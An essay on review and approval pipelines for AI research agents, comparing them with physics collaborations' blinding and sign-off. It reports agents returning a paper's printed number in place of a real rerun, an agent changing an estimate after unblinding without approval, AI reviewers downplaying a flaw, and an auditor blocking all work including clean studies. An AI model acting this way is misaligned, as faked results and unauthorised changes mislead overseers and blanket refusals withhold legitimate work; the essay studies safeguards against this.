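Permissions can fail without anyone noticing. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a model from one company audits research by a model from another. To test the auditors, Dong and Chen planted 43 defects in 30 pieces of synthetic research output and meant to keep the list of defects sealed. An AI audit of the project later found that an error in a settings file had made the list public from the start. Anyone could also have rebuilt the list from the public program that generated the defects.

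The custodian should therefore try to open the hidden files with the agents' own permissions before the work begins. As far as possible, STAR also kept the raw samples that experts handled during data-taking too small to show the effect. Limiting how many test scores agents can request offers similar protection.

### Freezing and rerunning the code

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so reviewers can compare hashes to confirm that the program they approved produced the result. Tian and colleagues' system records the code version and hashes of the data and software before it assigns processors to each run.

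Another agent can then rerun the code. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something the authors needed to explain or fix. The agent judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Private data or a very long running time can prevent a rerun without casting doubt on the research.

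An agent may also cheat at this task, perhaps unintentionally. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that lacked the files to reproduce a result sometimes returned the number printed in the paper. The rerunning agent should therefore not have access to the expected answer. Rerunning the same code would still repeat a bug like LHCb's pion bug, so for important results an agent should write a new program from the plan.

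Agents that inspect the work should not be able to change it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives its read-only auditors no tools for writing or editing, but it allows them shell commands, which can normally change files too. Making the files themselves read-only would be safer.

Standard tools would leave reviewers less to check. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) proposes that physicists turn settled calculations into tested, numbered operations that agents can call. Reviewers would mainly check whether the agent used and combined these operations correctly. The operations would have the same strengths and weaknesses as CMS's official recipes.

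### Answering comments and approving changes again

LHCb analysts must satisfy their reviewers on every comment before a paper can proceed. A pipeline can enforce this by refusing to start the next stage while any comment is open. At STAI-X, human reviewers approved 20 of the agent's objections, covering ten papers, and a paper could not enter the proceedings with an objection unresolved. The authors replied or made repairs, and the reviewers closed all 20, although some results remained only partly verified.

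A reply can satisfy a reviewer without solving the problem. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI checker rated manuscripts more favourably when only the accompanying explanations had been rewritten. The reviewer who raised an objection should therefore inspect the changed files before reading the reply. CrossAudit allows only a person, not the working agent, to dispute a finding, and any objection that is unresolved after three rounds goes to a person.

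A chemistry project has used a variant of CrossAudit. In 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that 20 of them had been fixed. Dong and Chen had no comparison without an auditor, so they can't say how many of the problems would have been found anyway.

Approval should lapse when the approved files change. CDF made its analysts go through approval again after they fixed a software bug, and a pipeline can enforce this automatically by tying each approval to a hash of the approved files. In Tian and colleagues' project, an agent could add a change without asking only if the researchers had delegated that decision and the latest version had passed its most recent review. Even then, the change could not touch the configurations, data, evaluation or rules. According to Moreno and colleagues, JFC's agent itself corrected a background estimate after seeing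 the first unblinded Higgs result. A rule like Tian and colleagues' would have sent that correction to a person.

The pipeline should treat the paper's wording separately from the analysis, because if correcting a typo also cancelled approval, people would soon approve everything without looking. Developers should also submit an unapproved change to check that the pipeline blocks it. An earlier version of CrossAudit had a program that verified approvals, but it wasn't connected to the part of the system that did the work.

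### Readers from outside the subject

Non-specialists noticed that the CMS three-boson paper could mislead readers. For a similar check on the filter study, an agent that has seen only the draft could write down what it thinks the study found. If it writes that filtering improves language models in general, the draft needs revision, because the study covered only one small model.

A language model probably would not replace a human outsider, because it has been trained on text about almost every subject and may fill in a missing step that would confuse a person. For an important result, it would be worth asking a colleague from another field.

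### Approval by a named person

Every ATLAS paper needs a signature from the spokesperson or a delegate. A pipeline can require similar human approval by putting it behind a login that no agent has. The best evidence that human approval helps comes from social science.

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran 200 studies of health and population data with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of them, the agents worked from the question to the paper without supervision. In the other half, a person approved the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication, and fixed programs replaced the agents' own code for data processing and estimation. Three experts judged the results and found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised studies and 16% of the others.

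A further 80 studies separated the two changes, with 20 studies for each combination.

| Share of studies with a failure | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Agents' own code | 45% | 70% |

On average, human approval reduced the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed programs reduced it by 30. Each figure has a statistical uncertainty of about 11 points, so the effect of human approval is a little under two sigma. Zhu and colleagues switched all three approvals on or off together, so it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear how the fixed programs helped, because data-processing errors were the main failure in only one study on each side of the larger experiment.

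The scoring probably also favours human approval. In the supervised half of the larger experiment, 35% of studies lacked a credible method for establishing cause, but only 16% counted as failures, probably because a study didn't count as a failure if the person refused to publish it. In one such study, the groups being compared were already diverging before the policy began. The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts, and the person eventually rejected the paper. This is a good reason to have an approver, but it is evidence that people stop bad papers, not that they improve the research.

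### A leak that more seeds would not reveal

Suppose the custodian wants to know whether the filter study would catch a serious bug. The custodian secretly copies 200 of the 2,000 test questions, with their answers, onto web pages in the pool of training data. The pages are tidy and well written, so the filter keeps them. Models trained without the filter learn almost nothing from these pages because they are so rare in the unfiltered pool.

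The filter itself does nothing, and all the models would normally get 60% of the questions right. If the filtered models get 95% of the leaked questions right, their overall score rises by

$$\frac{200}{2000}\times(95-60)=3.5\ \text{points}$$

With five seeds on each side and a standard deviation of one point, the difference has an uncertainty of √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 points. The false improvement is therefore about 5.5 sigma, far above the threshold in the plan. Ten seeds on each side would raise it to nearly 8 sigma.

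Rerunning the frozen code would reproduce the improvement. A new program written from the plan might also reproduce it if it used the same web pages. Hiding the test questions from the agents makes this bug harder to spot, because none of them can recognise a leaked question.

Only the custodian can compare the test with the training data, so the custodian should run a program that searches for long matching passages before releasing any scores. If the program finds a match, the agents remove the page containing it from the training data, retrain and ask for approval again. The test can still be used because nobody has seen a score. If the program ran after the scores were released, the custodian would need new questions.

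Searching for matching passages won't find a paraphrased question, so the custodian could also write 200 new questions after the agents have frozen their data. The filter's advantage should disappear on these. The auditors in *rTaste* also check the code for leakage, which could reveal a different version of the bug, such as a script that loads the wrong file.

No agent should be able to overrule the matching program. CrossAudit has this rule for all its scripted checks, and Dong and Chen give an example of why it is needed. They told an auditor to convert units before deciding whether two numbers disagreed. The auditor used the right conversion factor but multiplied incorrectly, and its error was up to 20 times the difference it was judging. A four-line script did the conversion correctly every time.

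### Which stages have the best evidence?

This ranking reflects how well people have tested each stage in AI pipelines, and several of the positions are close.

| Rank | Stage | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval by a named person | Fewer failures in Zhu and colleagues' 80 studies | Small samples, three approvals tested together |
| 2 | Plan approved first | Partly the same studies | Nobody has tested it separately |
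| 3 | Frozen code and a rerun | Audit of 133 conference results | Repeats errors in the code |
| 4 | Written answers | All 20 conference objections closed | No comparison group |
| 5 | Results hidden by permission | Long use of blinding in physics | Effect on agents unknown |
| 6 | New approval after changes | Working software | Effect on errors unknown |
| 7 | Readers from outside | One CMS paper | No test with agents |

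A stage with a low rank can still be worth adopting. Hiding the test questions, for example, takes little effort and prevents a well-understood bias, so developers should probably do it without waiting for a trial. Fixed programs, which aren't a review stage, had a larger measured effect than human approval.

### Reputation, memory and training

The risk of losing colleagues' respect may deter a physicist from approving a bad analysis, but it doesn't deter an AI agent. Developers can instead record how each reviewing agent performs on planted errors and use the results to decide which agents to trust. Continuous testing is practical because software can plant an error in a copy of a study and delete the copy afterwards.

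Ning and colleagues use a formula for another purpose that also works here. If a reviewer catches all $n$ planted errors, its true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 9.5% after 30 planted errors, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. The count also restarts when the model changes, and the chemistry project's 21 audits already involved four model identifiers.

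The test also needs clean studies, to expose an auditor that rejects everything. In CrossAudit's trial, an auditor based on GPT-5.1 caught 41 of the 43 planted defects but blocked all 30 pieces of work, including ten with no planted defect. It seems to have applied one ambiguous rule very literally. An auditor based on Claude caught 38 defects and blocked none of the clean pieces.

Reviewers' memory of past problems is harder to replace. A physicist who remembers LHCb's trouble with its tracking tables will ask about them in the next review, but an agent that starts fresh each time won't. JFC keeps a log of failed approaches within a single analysis. A searchable archive of past reviews could serve the same purpose across a collaboration.

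CMS has a similar prototype. *MITRA* (Mallampalli and Dasu, 2026) describes an assistant that finds the relevant analysis from its abstract, asks the user to confirm the choice, and then answers questions from that analysis's documents. When users phrased questions in their own words, the top passage was relevant 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a keyword search. When questions used the documents' exact wording, both methods always ranked a relevant passage first. The test was probably small, since six out of eight is 75% and one out of eight is about 13%. A study with real users is still to come.

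MITRA searches analysis notes. Reviewers' comments would be more useful for this purpose, because they record what colleagues doubted and how the analysts answered. They are also confidential, but MITRA runs entirely on the collaboration's own computers, which would help keep them private. However, those computers can run only a fairly small model.

Reviewers who read old comments first might look only for the mistakes those comments describe. It would be better to have them write down their own objections first, then search the archive for any they missed.

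Physicists also differ in their training, while different AI models make many of the same mistakes. Developers can at least avoid making agents more alike. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions to give agents the task without the favoured hypothesis, and to let them share ideas only after they have recorded their own findings. This keeps them from copying one another, but it can't give them knowledge they all lack.

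### How many approvals can people give?

AI review takes little time. The chemistry project's audits took a median of six minutes, and the next audit usually started about half an hour after the last one ended. Dong and Chen call human time the truly scarce resource, but they didn't record how much of it the repairs took. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long their approvers spent on each decision either.

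By a rough calculation, one copy of JFC could produce about 17 drafts a week. If a careful approval takes half an hour, one approval per draft would take 8.5 hours a week, three would take 25.5, and approval at all seven stages would take nearly 60. The approver would have to hire help, slow the agents down or stop reading carefully.

This is the main argument for having few human gates. *Clarus* (2026), which describes a network of research agents, also recommends matching the strength of an audit to the risk, because audits cause delays and introduce errors of their own. Sending only disputed cases to people saves time if the AI auditors are good, but if they block everything, as one auditor did, every case would reach a person.

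The argument for more gates is that an early mistake can waste all the work that follows. In Tian and colleagues' study of eight runs, the agents used 315 hours of processor time, but a person could have read the plan in minutes. A person who sees only the final paper may also find it hard to reject months of work, or to judge the method without being influenced by the result. An earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' system, described in *HLER* (2026), had human gates only for the question and publication. The later version added one for the method, but nobody has compared the two.

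Requiring human approval before training, before the test and before release seems a reasonable starting point for a study like the data filter. Software and other agents can handle the remaining stages and call a person when a check fails or the agents propose departing from the plan. Approving whole studies instead of single runs also means fewer approvals. Tian and colleagues recorded 482 runs in 36 days but needed only 12 plans, or about one for every 40 runs.

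Developers should measure the approvers as well as the agents. They could record how long each decision takes, and occasionally send an approver a copy of a study with a planted error. If approvers start missing the kinds of errors they used to catch, the agents are probably producing more than people can check.
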